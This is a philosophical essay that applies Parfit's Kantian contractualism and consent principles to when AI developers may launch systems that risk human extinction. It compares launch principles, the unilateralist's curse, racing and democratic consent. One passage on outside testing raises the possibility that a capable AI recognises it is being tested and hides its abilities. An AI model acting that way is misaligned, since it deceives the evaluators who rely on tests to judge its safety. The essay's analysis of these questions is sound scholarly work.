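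### When the test and expected value disagree

The table compares the cases. In each of them, expected value favours the option in the third column.

| Choice | Who gains from launching now | Impartially better | What passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at 20% or wait for 5% | The old and the ill | Waiting | Waiting |
| Launch at 20% or wait for 18%, ignoring later generations | The old and the ill | Launching | Launching |
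| Launch at 20% or never build, when some people would gain nothing | Most people | Never building | Never building |
| Launch at 20% or never build, when everyone has a strong personal reason to launch | Everyone | Never building | Both, unless impartial reasons are decisive |

These verdicts assume that everyone could rationally accept the gamble with the greatest expected value, a claim that Parfit needs but does not establish. If they could, that gamble always passes the test. A worse option passes only if each person it affects has a personal reason to accept it that is strong enough to stand against the impartial reasons to refuse. The test therefore agrees with expected value when at least one person lacks such a reason, and is more permissive when everyone has one. If the assumption is false, as the case of the dying daughter suggests it may be, the test can also forbid the gamble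 with the greatest expected value.

The result of the test depends heavily on which options are available. Bostrom thinks the leading AI company is only a few months ahead of its competitors. Suppose it could launch now at a 20% risk, but that if it waited, a more careless rival would launch six months later at a 30% risk. The company could not then bring about a five-year wait and a 5% risk alone. Its launch would be better for practically everyone than its rival's, and the 30-year-old who had decisive reason to refuse it would now have decisive reason to want it. If the two companies could agree to wait, and each could check that the other was keeping the agreement, she would again have decisive reason to refuse the launch.

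## Which principle about extinction risk would be best for everyone to accept

The earlier example assumed that one company could launch at a 20% risk and its rival at 30%. Real developers have to guess at their risks, and several will be guessing at once. A developer who considers only whether people could rationally consent to her own launch may overlook what would happen if every other developer reasoned as she does. The Kantian Contractualist Formula takes this into account, and Parfit argues that it supports the principles that it would be best for everyone to accept, which he calls optimific.

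As Hooker emphasises, the test applies to rules and only indirectly to acts, so a positive expected value does not by itself permit a developer to launch. Even a launch that would make things go best is wrong if the best principle forbids it. Expected value may still help us compare principles, since nobody knows exactly how things would go if people accepted them.

Here are three candidates:

- **Own Estimate:** launch whenever, by your own estimate, launching has a higher expected value than not launching.
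- **Fixed Ceiling:** launch only if you estimate that the risk of extinction is below a certain figure, such as 2%.
- **Outside Authorization:** launch only if independent experts have examined the system and a body acting for the people at risk has approved it.

Each of these principles has a counterpart in the debate about AI. A developer who put her own figures into Bostrom's calculations and acted on the result would be following Own Estimate. Aaronson's limit of 2% suggests a Fixed Ceiling. Häggström's demand that developers first get the agreement of most of the world's population is a very strong form of Outside Authorization. Häggström criticises Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published early in 2026, for listing many dangers and then insisting that developers must continue. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and by September Amodei was himself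 arguing for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two obvious objections to slowing down are that delay will lead to deaths and that careless rivals will not wait, and both also apply to strict principles about launching.

### Biased and mistaken estimates

Own Estimate would work fairly well if developers knew the risks and cared about everyone equally. But someone who has spent years building a system will want to believe that it is safe. Häggström remarks that high intelligence does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning. He suspects Amodei of wanting glory more than money, and fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. His suspicion about Amodei's motives is hard to check, but the point about motivated reasoning does not depend on it. Häggström also says that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper "gives me nightmares". He is objecting to people accepting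 a certain way of reasoning, and his objection could be a good one even if every calculation in the paper were correct.

Own Estimate also causes problems when nobody is biased or selfish. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of several people can act alone, and each acts on her own judgement of the common good, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

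In their model, an act has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it with a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is less than *x*. If *V* is negative, the probability that at least one person wrongly thinks it positive is

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that launching a certain AI system has a value of −1. A single developer would have a 16% chance of launching it by mistake. With four developers, the chance that at least one launches it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

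The model does not fit AI perfectly. It assumes that people's errors are independent, but AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made the same error, adding more companies would not make a mistaken launch more likely, but none of them could correct the others. The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it, which is false if some companies are more careful than others.

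Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the excess of harmful acts. One method comes from auctions, where the winner has often overestimated the value of what she is buying, so a sensible bidder bids less than her estimate. Similarly, a developer could assume that she is the most optimistic of the group and reduce her estimate accordingly. If good and bad initiatives are equally common in the model, each person in a group of two should act only when her estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it is above 1.

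A defender of Own Estimate may say that a competent estimate already includes this correction. But whether a principle is optimific depends on what people who accepted it would really do, and the developer with the most confidence in her own judgement will probably correct it least.

A Fixed Ceiling also lets the most optimistic developer decide, though it looks stricter. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the ceiling is 2%. Suppose also that about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, with the rest spread equally above and below. Then about 7% of estimates would be under 2%. If five developers each made an independent estimate, there would be a 31% chance that at least one of them thought the ceiling allowed her to launch.

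Outside Authorization removes much of this danger, because an outside body can combine the estimates. If it took the geometric mean of the same five estimates, that mean would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below 2%. Bostrom and colleagues compare their result with Condorcet's jury theorem to make the general point that as a group gets larger, its average judgement tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it.

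Combining estimates does not help if the experts have all missed the same thing. Häggström doubts that existing tests can show that a powerful system is safe. No finite number of tests can cover every situation the system will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in OpenAI's GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. We could then trust the tests only if we already knew that the system was not deceiving us. Häggström is criticising the companies' own testing, but outside experts who used the same methods would face the same difficulties. They might have to say that they cannot tell how dangerous a system is, and under a good form of Outside Authorization this would usually be a reason to refuse approval.

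The authorizing body could also be too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If a launch had a value of +1 and five governments each had a veto, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would mistakenly forbid it. A majority vote or a combined estimate would therefore be better than requiring unanimity.

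### Small risks that add up

Aaronson has been widely associated with the figure of 2%, but he has used it for two different things. As Aaronson explains in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, his Faust parameter is the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said that it might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this to be his estimate of the danger from AI. When they asked him for one, he put the probability that the race to build generative AI would be a central cause of human extinction at around 2% as well, and thought it at least as likely to be a central cause of humanity's being saved. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he found the figure by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends who fear AI might think sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might:

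√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

The joke shows that a Fixed Ceiling may do little to restrain people when the estimates are so rough. Someone whose limit was 2% could reasonably have judged the risk to be above or below it.

Häggström objects that such risks accumulate. Even if the estimates are accurate, 35 independent risks of 2% leave humanity only about a 49% chance of survival. This refutes a principle that lets developers take a 2% risk at every release, but not Aaronson, who was describing the risk he would accept once for a very large benefit. A better principle would limit the total risk to 2%. Each of 35 equally risky releases could then carry a risk of about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. But if five companies each treated the whole 2% as their own and used it, the combined risk would be almost 10%. A Fixed Ceiling on the total therefore needs something like an outside authority to keep count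 and divide the permitted risk among companies.

The risks may not be independent. If all the systems depend on the same safety method, and there is a 2% chance that it doesn't work at all, the combined risk could be close to 2% however many systems developers release. Surviving the early releases would be some evidence that the method works, but weak evidence about much more capable systems, on which it might fail for the first time.

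Parfit's last work helps to explain why it might be wrong to impose even a very small risk. According to Hooker, Parfit discusses acts that pollute the air or warm the climate, each of which imperceptibly harms a great many people. He concludes that we can best explain why these acts are wrong by appealing to what people do together and to the rules it would be best for everyone to follow. A developer whose release carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction could truthfully say that she had hardly changed anyone's chance of survival. But ten thousand such releases would together carry a risk of nearly 10%, and the best principle might forbid many of them for that reason.

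Repeated risks are a problem for Own Estimate even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that every launch carries a 2% risk of extinction and, if it succeeds, makes humanity's future 3% better. Each launch has a positive expected value, because 0.98 × 1.03 is slightly more than 1. After 200 launches, the expected value of the future would be about 6.5 times its initial value, but humanity would have less than a 2% chance of still existing. Nearly all the value would come from the small chance of a future several hundred times as good.

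This example also casts doubt on ranking *principles* by their expected value, since a principle of always taking such gambles would rank above a principle of stopping. One possible answer is that there is a limit to how good the future can get, as in the more cautious version of Growiec and Prettner's model. Another is that people may have more impartial reason to want humanity to survive than to want a tiny chance of something magnificent. Parfit could accept either answer if he extended his definition of the best outcome to risky prospects.

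### Races

Suppose that two companies could each launch now or wait until the risk has fallen to 5%. Each thinks that its own launch would carry a 20% risk now and its rival's a 30% risk, and each wants only what is best for everyone. Own Estimate requires each company to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to launch first if it expects its rival to launch. Both companies could therefore follow the principle by waiting or by racing to launch, though racing is far more dangerous. In *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, Podgorski credits Gibbard and Regan with the general point that, when the effects of our acts depend on what others do, everyone can do what act consequentialism requires and the results may still be much worse than they could have been.

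If both companies accepted a Fixed Ceiling of 2% or Outside Authorization, neither could justify launching by saying that the other was about to. Under the Fixed Ceiling, they would have to keep waiting even at a 5% risk. Outside Authorization has the further advantage that inspectors who visit both companies can tell each what the other is doing. A company that would gladly wait if its rival did would then have some reason to believe its rival was waiting.

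### What strict principles cost

The main objection to a strict principle is that people die while developers wait for permission. At the present rate, about 31 million people would die during a six-month review. If a successful launch would have saved them all, this would be a terrible loss, but it is less than 0.4% of the people now alive. So even if we ignore future generations, the review is worth the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. In the example of the five developers, there was a 31% chance that somebody would launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the risk of extinction was about 3%. An outside review that almost eliminated this risk would be worth the delay.

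The best form of Outside Authorization would apply only to systems capable enough for extinction to be a serious possibility. Most AI systems are not nearly so dangerous, and reviewing all of them would do more harm than good. The principle would also have to be fairly simple. Hooker's point about the difficulty of teaching rules applies to companies and governments as well as to children, and a long list of exceptions would let every developer dispute whether the principle applied to it.

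Delay would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Even before recent progress in AI, Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, well above 2%. He favours continuing AI research "with extreme caution, but proceeding". The danger of waiting is a serious objection to a Fixed Ceiling. If humanity had a 70% chance of a long future without superintelligence and a 95% chance with it, a 2% ceiling would still forbid the launch because it carried a 5% risk. An authorizing body could compare the danger of launching with the danger of waiting, and approve the launch.

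If everyone would accept whichever principle we chose, the best one would probably be a form of Outside Authorization that applied only to very capable systems. The authorizing body would combine the judgements of many experts and track the total risk, and no single member would have a veto. Some people would die because of this principle, but if Parfit is right that Blue could rationally choose principles under which she dies young, these people could rationally choose it too.

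### When some developers reject the principle

Not everyone will accept this principle. Philosophers call this problem the *ideal world objection*, and Parfit illustrates it with pacifism. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful. But if most people accepted it and a few did not, nobody could defend the victims of those few. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, argues that rule consequentialism, Kant's Law of Nature Formula and Scanlon's contractualism all face the objection, so Parfit could not avoid it by giving up one part of the Triple Theory. For AI, the worry is that careful developers would wait for the authorizing body's approval while a careless one launched without it.

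We could add an exception that lets a company launch without permission if a rival is about to launch something more dangerous. The table gives invented figures for the risk of extinction with and without this exception.

| Principle | Everyone accepts it | A careless company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No launch without authorization | 5% | 30% |
| The same, with an exception for dangerous rivals | 8% | 20% |

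The exception makes things slightly worse when everyone accepts the principle, because a company will sometimes launch out of a mistaken fear of its rivals. But if someone refuses to accept the principle, the exception makes things better, assuming that the careful company's launch would prevent the careless company from launching.

Philosophers disagree about which column should decide the matter. In *On What Matters*, Parfit suggests that we should follow the principles that would make things go best at *every* level of acceptance. The philosopher Michael Ridge objects that there may be no such principles, in which case nothing would be required of anyone. In the table, for example, each version of the principle is best in one column and worse in the other. Ridge instead proposes *variable-rate* rule utilitarianism, on which we work out the expected value of each set of rules at every level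 of acceptance from 0% to 100%, and choose the set with the highest average. If the right-hand column describes every level below 100%, the average risk is about 30% without the exception and 20% with it, so we should include it.

Tobia objects in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* that Ridge treats all levels of acceptance as equally likely. If we count in whole percentages, full acceptance is only one level out of 101, so it hardly affects the average, even if a treaty with good inspections has made it very likely. Tobia would weight each level by how likely it would be if people adopted the principle. With these weights and the figures in the table, the version without the exception is better if the chance of full acceptance is above 77%.

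Tobia's proposal seems the most sensible for AI. It has another advantage, because the chance that everyone accepts a principle may depend on which principle it is. If every company knows that the others may launch whenever they are frightened enough, each has more reason to be frightened. Suppose there is an 80% chance that everyone would accept the strict version, but only a 60% chance that everyone would accept the version with the exception. The risk would then be 10% under the strict version and 12.8% under the other.

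A percentage also leaves out who accepts a principle. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher contrast Ridge's view with fixed-rate views, which compare rules at a single level of acceptance. Hooker recommends 90%. Podgorski objects with the example of a rule that the wealthiest tenth of people should give half their income to charity. If 90% of people accepted this rule, it would do a great deal of good, unless the other 10% were the wealthy. Similarly, an agreement by nine out of ten companies to wait for authorization would achieve a lot if the tenth were years behind, but very little if it were the leader.

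Podgorski thinks these repairs all fail for a deeper reason. Rule consequentialists tell you what to do by looking at what would happen in worlds you cannot bring about. He imagines a device that would do immense good if everyone did a jumping jack at noon, and another that would destroy the universe if anyone did one when not everyone had accepted the rule to do so. The best rule for everyone to accept might be to do the jumping jack, but in the actual world, where most people have never heard of the rule, you clearly shouldn't. Podgorski adds that if we let the effects of each person's compliance in her actual circumstances override everything else, rule consequentialism may collapse into act consequentialism. A developer would then have to rely on Own Estimate again.

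This is a strong objection to rule consequentialism as a complete theory of right and wrong. It is a weaker objection to Outside Authorization, because the case for that principle does not depend only on distant worlds. A developer who submits to outside review reduces the danger from her own mistakes whether or not anyone else does the same. She also makes it easier for others to agree, because they have one less rival to fear.

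What she may do when a rival refuses is harder to say. The argument that she should launch first works only if her launch would stop his. If her system carries a 20% risk, and he then launches his own at 30% anyway, the combined risk is

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%,

which is worse than if she had done nothing. She would need good evidence that her system could prevent his launch, and that his really would be more dangerous. Since he probably thinks the same about hers, neither of them should be the judge of this. The outside experts could examine her claim, and they could do so even if he had refused to let them examine his system.

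Letting threats succeed is also dangerous. Hooker quotes Parfit's view that when someone threatens to kill many people unless we kill a few, it may be wrong to give in, because this would encourage more threats and might lead to more deaths. Similarly, if careful companies dropped their restrictions whenever a rival announced that he was about to launch, rivals could remove those restrictions just by making announcements. A careful developer therefore has reason to try other things before dropping her restrictions, such as offering to stop if her rival does, telling governments what she knows, and sharing any research that would make his system safer.

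## Actual consent, rights and the charge that the test is empty

An authorizing body could stop a reckless launch on behalf of the people at risk, but they would still not have agreed to anything. Several critics think actual agreement is what matters. They say Parfit gives up the protection that an appeal to consent ought to provide, because he asks only what people *could* rationally accept.

Parfit claims that everyone could rationally accept whatever would make things go best. Suppose everyone could also rationally accept the gamble with the greatest expected value. A developer who worked out that launching had the greatest expected value would then know, without asking anybody, that everyone could rationally consent to it. This would be true even if the launch had a 30% chance of killing everyone, as long as the possible benefits were large enough. The Consent Principle would be *empty*,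 in the sense that it would never forbid what a consequentialist wanted to do. This is more serious than Chappell's complaint that the principle adds no reasons of its own, because people who appeal to consent usually hope to stop something.

Allan Gibbard raises a similar doubt about Kant in his London Review of Books review of Parfit's book. He discusses the killing of a young man for his organs. Many philosophers think Kant's formulas explain why this is wrong, because killing him without his consent fails to respect his rational nature. Gibbard remarks that, on first inspection, it isn't clear that the formulas exclude utilitarianism. The appeal to consent does little to exclude it if "consent" means what the young man could rationally accept, since by Parfit's reasoning he could rationally choose to die to save several strangers.

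### Consent that nobody can withdraw

Parfit addresses the problem most directly when he discusses rape. A rapist might claim that his victim could have rationally consented to sex with him. Parfit agrees that this would be no defence, even if true, because she did not consent. He adds that she could not have rationally consented to his doing this *without* her actual consent. Persson's objection extends this reasoning to every kind of act, which would turn the Consent Principle into the Veto Principle.

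Parfit avoids this by building binding consent into the principle. Under the revised version, it is wrong to treat people in ways "to which they could not have rationally given, in advance, their unconditional consent", and he says this rules out almost all cases of rape.

The word "almost" is worrying. Suppose a woman could have rationally bound herself in this way, perhaps because many lives depended on it, but never did. If a man goes ahead against her will, the revised principle does not imply that he acts wrongly, because it still depends only on what she could have agreed to. But surely he does act wrongly, because she did not agree. To explain this, Parfit needs a principle about actual consent.

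Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, repeats a complaint by the American philosopher Susan Wolf that Parfit ignores the importance of actual consent. Parfit replies by quoting *On What Matters*, where he wrote that many acts are wrong because people have not actually agreed to them, although they could rationally have done so. For such cases he suggested the **Rights Principle**, on which each of us has a right that others not treat us in "certain ways" unless we have actually agreed.

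The Rights Principle covers only "certain ways" of treating people, so it does not give everyone a veto over everything. A woman has a right that nobody have sex with her without her consent, but no right that a publisher's adviser recommend her book. The principle does not specify which other acts it covers. It is hard to decide whether it covers imposing a risk of death. Being killed is worse than most assaults, but everyone who drives a car imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it.

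### Binding consent to AI

Could someone rationally give irrevocable consent to AI development, even though later evidence might show that it is more dangerous than she had thought? Parfit describes two situations in which binding consent makes sense. Before anaesthetics, patients knew that pain would distort their judgement, so they had good reason to tell the surgeon to ignore whatever they screamed. In *Earthquake*, it might be dangerous for the rescuers to stop once they had started to save Black, so they might need to know that you would not change your mind.

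The surgical patient is a poor model for someone who changes her mind about AI. The patient's later judgement is worse than her earlier one, whereas a person who withdraws her support because a safety test has gone badly knows more than she did before. Chwang, a philosopher who thinks consent given after the event can sometimes count, suggests that a person's attitude when she is better informed should perhaps count more heavily. He also points out that people may agree in advance because they see the future "through rose-tinted spectacles". Public panic might occasionally distort judgement as surgical pain does. After a frightening but harmless accident, people might want to stop a project that was in fact safe. This is a reason to review the evidence calmly before acting on their change of mind, but not a reason to ignore it.

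Suppose that an AI system now seems to have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that two years of tests will remove much of the uncertainty. There is a 90% chance that the tests will reduce the estimate to 2%, and a 10% chance that they will raise it to 82%:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%.

A woman who binds herself now accepts the whole 10% risk. If she keeps the right to refuse after bad results, her risk is only 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%, although she also has a 10% chance of going without the benefits. After bad results, a launch would carry an 82% risk, which would be worth accepting for her own sake only if success were more than five and a half times as good for her as her ordinary prospects. In that case she could still agree to the launch. She therefore loses nothing by keeping the right, and it might save her life. Unless she has some special reason to bind herself, she could not rationally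 give it up.

The rescuers' need for certainty is more relevant at the moment of launch. If nobody could switch off a superintelligence, withdrawing consent after the launch would be useless, as it is for a parachutist who has already jumped. People may still have sufficient reason to consent to something irreversible, so the revised principle does not forbid every irreversible launch. But it does count against treating agreement to one stage of a project as agreement to all the later ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in a technical report quoted by Häggström that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, but added that "further research is needed". Someone who accepted that release for those reasons did not thereby accept whatever the company might build next.

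Another reason for binding consent applies only when very many people are at risk. If each of eight billion people kept a personal right to stop the launch, somebody would use it, perhaps out of spite or by mistake. Each person could therefore rationally give up this right, as long as some trustworthy body could still stop the launch if the evidence changed. She would be binding herself to a procedure for deciding about the risk, rather than to the risk itself.

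### Wolf on autonomy

The second volume of *On What Matters* includes commentaries by Wolf, Barbara Herman, Allen Wood and T. M. Scanlon, along with Parfit's replies. Wolf objects that Parfit's reading of Kant leaves out respect for *autonomy*, a person's authority over her own life. As Kirchin explains her view, Parfit looks for reasons that would justify a choice the person *could* make and ignores the choice she does make. In Parfit's example *Means*, you could save White's life only by injuring Grey, who has not agreed to it. Wolf thinks there are considerations for and against this, but she finds it odd to say that saving White would satisfy a principle about consent.

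Parfit can answer that the Rights Principle may protect Grey. That is a good reply to the charge that he ignores actual consent altogether, but Wolf still seems right about the Consent Principle. It permits you to injure Grey because Grey has reason to accept the injury, and it would still permit this if Grey begged you to stop.

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two things that actual consent may protect. *Nonalienation* is, roughly, living in a way that fits your own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is having the last word about what happens to you. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because of what she most cares about, giving it to her fits her values, even though she has not made the decision.

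Parfit's test does not protect sovereignty, and it may not even protect nonalienation, because it concerns what people have reason to accept, whatever their commitments. For example, a monk may have spent his life preparing to die at the natural time. On Parfit's theory of reasons, he might still have sufficient reason to accept a 10% risk of death for the chance of living 1,400 years. Under the test, he could then rationally consent to a launch that conflicts with his life's purpose.

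Wolf also attacks Parfit's argument for rule consequentialism. She thinks that people who refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley are moved both by his innocence and by distress at the idea of someone else deciding what to do with his life. Many of us care more about controlling what happens to our own bodies than about minimizing our risk of death, and Wolf thinks this preference is rational. If so, everyone could rationally choose a principle that protected people from such interference, even if more people would die as a result. Since she allows that everyone could also rationally choose the optimific principles, Parfit's uniqueness condition would fail.

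Parfit replies that any principle everyone could rationally choose in this way must be optimific. By the "best" outcome he means the one that, impartially, we have most reason to want, which need not be the one with the most welfare. If everyone had sufficient reason to choose a ban on pushing people off bridges, that would be because a world with such a ban was the one we had most reason, impartially, to want, and so the ban would be optimific.

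Parfit's critics should welcome one implication of the reply. If people's control over their own lives helps to make an outcome good, a developer who counts only deaths and cures has miscalculated the expected value of launching, because she has left out the fact that eight billion people had no say. But she could include this fact and still find that large enough benefits outweighed it, so the reply does not show that respect for autonomy rules out launching whatever the benefits.

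Kirchin thinks that Parfit and Wolf use "rational" in different senses. He takes Wolf to mean that a preference for autonomy is reasonable and understandable, even when autonomy and welfare cannot be compared on a common scale. In *Responses*, Parfit answers that he allows for something like this, since two very different things may be *imprecisely* equally good. Neither is then better, and a small improvement in one would not make it the better of the two.

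This concedes a good deal to Wolf. Suppose one principle lets experts approve a launch, and another also requires the public to approve it in a vote. The vote would take a year, in which some 62 million people would die of ordinary causes, but it would give people some control over their future. If the two principles are imprecisely equally good, shortening the vote by a week would not make either one clearly better than the other. Everyone might then be able to choose either principle, and we could not use the Kantian formula to decide whether we had to hold the vote.

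### Wood and Herman on Kant's method

Wood objects to Parfit's whole method in ethics, which is to test precise principles against our intuitions about cases like *Bridge* and revise whichever seems less secure. Wood prefers a method he finds in Kant, Bentham and Mill. They begin with a fundamental idea about what morality is, such as its connection with rationality or human happiness, and intuitions about particular cases cannot overturn this idea. They derive more specific principles from it, then use judgement to apply them to particular situations.

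Wood thinks trolley cases distort our thinking. They leave out most of the rights and entitlements people have in real life, and give us a certainty about the future that real people lack. They encourage us to suppose that human lives have "the sort of value that can be measured and reckoned up". They also force us to choose between the options on offer, when the right response might be to ask how anyone came to face such a choice. Wood compares this to war, where counting the dead may be the only rational way left to think because the situation is already inhuman. He thinks one of our main tasks is to change such situations so that we no longer have to think about people this way.

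Parfit answers that most philosophers who use such cases, including Philippa Foot, Judith Thomson, Frances Kamm and Warren Quinn, use them to argue *against* consequentialism. He adds that Wolf wanted him to rely more on intuitions about particular cases, whereas Wood wanted him to rely more on general principles, and that we should do both. Kirchin also defends Parfit, arguing that a health service with too few resources has to compare what different patients would gain, and that there is nothing monstrous about managers who try to do this fairly.

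Kirchin's defence is convincing for hospitals, where the managers usually did not cause the shortage. It is less convincing for a race between AI companies. If one company can launch at a 20% risk of extinction and its rival at 30%, the test may show that everyone could rationally accept the 20% launch. But the companies created this choice, and together they could end it. Wood's complaint has some force against anyone who compares only the two launches. It does not refute the Consent Principle, because the result of applying the principle changes once an agreement to wait becomes possible. However, the principle does not require anyone to seek that agreement.

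Herman's criticisms concern motives and the description of acts. According to Kirchin, she thinks Parfit goes too far in ignoring how people's motives affect the moral worth of what they do, though she does not object to looking for connections between moral theories. Parfit would reply that an act can lack moral worth without being wrong, as when his egoist pays his debts only to protect his reputation. That seems a fair answer in the case of AI, since a developer's wish to cure cancer or become famous does not itself change how dangerous a launch is, although someone who wants fame may take less care.

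Herman's question about how to find the morally relevant description of an act is harder for Parfit. He suggests looking at what people are intentionally doing. If a thief steals a wallet from a woman who is dressed in white and eating strawberries, what matters is that he means to steal, not what she is wearing or eating. But a developer intends to cure diseases, not to kill anyone. If we described her act only by what she intended, everyone could consent to it. The description must also include the danger she foresees. And it must specify how much of her project people are supposed to be accepting, because someone could rationally consent to launching a system that has passed its tests but not to launching it whatever the tests show.

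Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts that Kant was talking about consent. In Kant's sentence about the lying promise, the word translated as "agree to" is *einstimmen*, which Rosen says Kant uses for agreement in the sense of coincidence, as when two watches agree. The German for consenting is *zustimmen*, which never appears in Kant's moral writings. Rosen thinks that Kant's ethics rests instead on *dignity*. Unlike something with a price, something with dignity has no equivalent that can replace it. Kant thinks only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. We can neither increase nor destroy this value, but we must always respect it.

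On this reading, Kant limits the pursuit of good outcomes without relying on consent, so he escapes the charge of emptiness. But Rosen grants that Parfit would probably be disappointed to find no procedure here for telling right from wrong. The lack of a procedure makes it difficult to judge risks. A bus driver who sets out on a frosty morning puts every passenger in some danger, and nobody thinks she fails to respect their dignity. If a developer who imposes a 10% risk of death does fail to respect people's dignity, we need to know what level of risk makes the difference, and we cannot get that from the idea of dignity.

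Another Kantian, Pauline Kleingeld, does require actual consent. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* reports her view that anyone you want to use as a means must be competent and mature enough to consent, and must understand what you are trying to achieve, how you plan to use her and what this will require of her. Hardly anyone has given AI companies this kind of consent. But Kleingeld's requirement is about *using* people, and most of the people AI endangers would die as a side effect, without serving anyone's purpose. The same is true of the passengers in Häggström's taxi, whose deaths would do nothing to get the car across the gap. A rule against using people without their consent therefore misses the main complaint about AI, which is that developers put people in danger without asking them.

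### Vetoes and votes

If people have a right not to be endangered without their consent, each of them can seemingly veto any project that would endanger her. Häggström worried about this when he considered extending informed consent beyond medicine. The closest comparison to AI he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect practically everyone. Sven Ove Hansson objects that any requirement weaker than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A patient can opt out of an operation by going home, but nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence by deciding not to use it.

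In practice, a veto for everyone would be a ban. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that they would all agree would be about 1 in 3,000:

(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.0003.

A defender of rights could say that the veto applies only to large risks. Everyone would then have a veto over a launch with a 10% risk of extinction, but not over a new railway. This view is coherent, and many people would welcome the protection. But it would let one person prevent a launch even if humanity would very probably die out without it. Someone who thinks the right can be overridden in that case must say how much has to be at stake, and that makes large expected benefits relevant again.

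Häggström demands democratic consent partly for reasons other than the danger of extinction. Even if everything went well, advanced AI would probably severely disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society, and he thinks that doing this without a clear democratic decision would seem unjust to everyone.

A democratic vote differs in kind from individual consent. If you refuse an operation, your neighbours cannot consent to it for you by voting three to two in favour. If 60% of humanity voted for a launch, the other 3.2 billion people, including some children too young to vote, would still face the risk without having agreed to it. A vote can give people an equal share in a decision that no one of them could fairly make alone, which is a kind of sovereignty, though each person's portion is very small. But the vote must include the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of them,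 so an American election, however well informed, would give the other 96% no share in the decision.

Voters may also agree to things that they have decisive reason to refuse. As Kahn recounts, O'Neill objects to relying on actual consent because, if Marx was right, people may give it out of false consciousness, which makes it spurious. Companies that would profit from a launch have an interest in persuading people that it is safe. Suppose an advertising campaign persuaded everyone alive to vote for a launch with a 60% chance of killing them all. Their actual consent would be unanimous, but the launch would still violate the Consent Principle if even one of them had decisive reason to refuse. In this respect Parfit's test is stricter than a vote. He allows that this may make it too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, since we may think people are entitled to make foolish choices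 for themselves. That worry is much weaker when each foolish voter also endangers everyone else.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support. Scientific agreement is evidence about what people could rationally accept, and public support shows what they do accept. The statement does not specify how large a majority is needed, or in which countries. A man with a fatal illness might object that he will die before either condition is met. But to show that the delay violated his rights, he would have to claim a right to have other people risk extinction for his sake, which is harder to believe in than their right not to be put in danger.

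### Whether the test is empty

The charge is right that if everyone could always rationally accept the best gamble, the Consent Principle would place no limit on a consequentialist who calculates correctly. But not everyone may be able to. Some parents may be unable to rationally accept the death of a child, however much good would come of it, and the principle would then forbid some of the best gambles. This would hardly help people who want a useful restriction on AI, because in such cases the principle may also condemn every alternative.

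The principle still forbids some important acts, because most people who endanger others are not impartial consequentialists. Suppose that a company could earn an extra $100 billion by launching a year early, and that this would raise the risk of extinction by five percentage points. The early launch would kill 400 million people on average. A healthy young woman with no shares in the company could not rationally accept that, and we know this without deciding how to weigh lives against money. The same is true if a government launches early to gain a lead over its enemies. An honest expected-value calculation would also condemn these acts, but it is easy to hide a great deal in one large figure for the benefits. This is harder under the Consent Principle, because the developer must explain what reason each person has to accept the risk, including those who would get nothing.

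Parfit never intended the Consent Principle to protect people on its own. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* notes that, because he thinks people can rationally consent to some wrong acts, he also considers the other part of Kant's formula, about treating people merely as means. He also adds the Rights Principle. Someone can therefore complain that nobody asked her about AI while accepting everything Parfit says about rational consent, and even while admitting that she could rationally have said yes.

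This is the most faithful reply to the charge, but it relies on the Rights Principle, and how much that principle can rule out depends on why people have rights. Perhaps they have them because everyone could rationally choose principles that grant them. Parfit argues that these are the optimific principles, so people's rights would be only as strong as it is best for them to be. If things would go best under a rule that let experts approve launches without a vote, nobody would have a right to a vote. The charge of emptiness then applies again, this time to the choice of principles. If people's rights do not depend on which principles would be best, they can rule out a launch that would make things go best. But then those rights limit what developers may do, whatever people could rationally accept.

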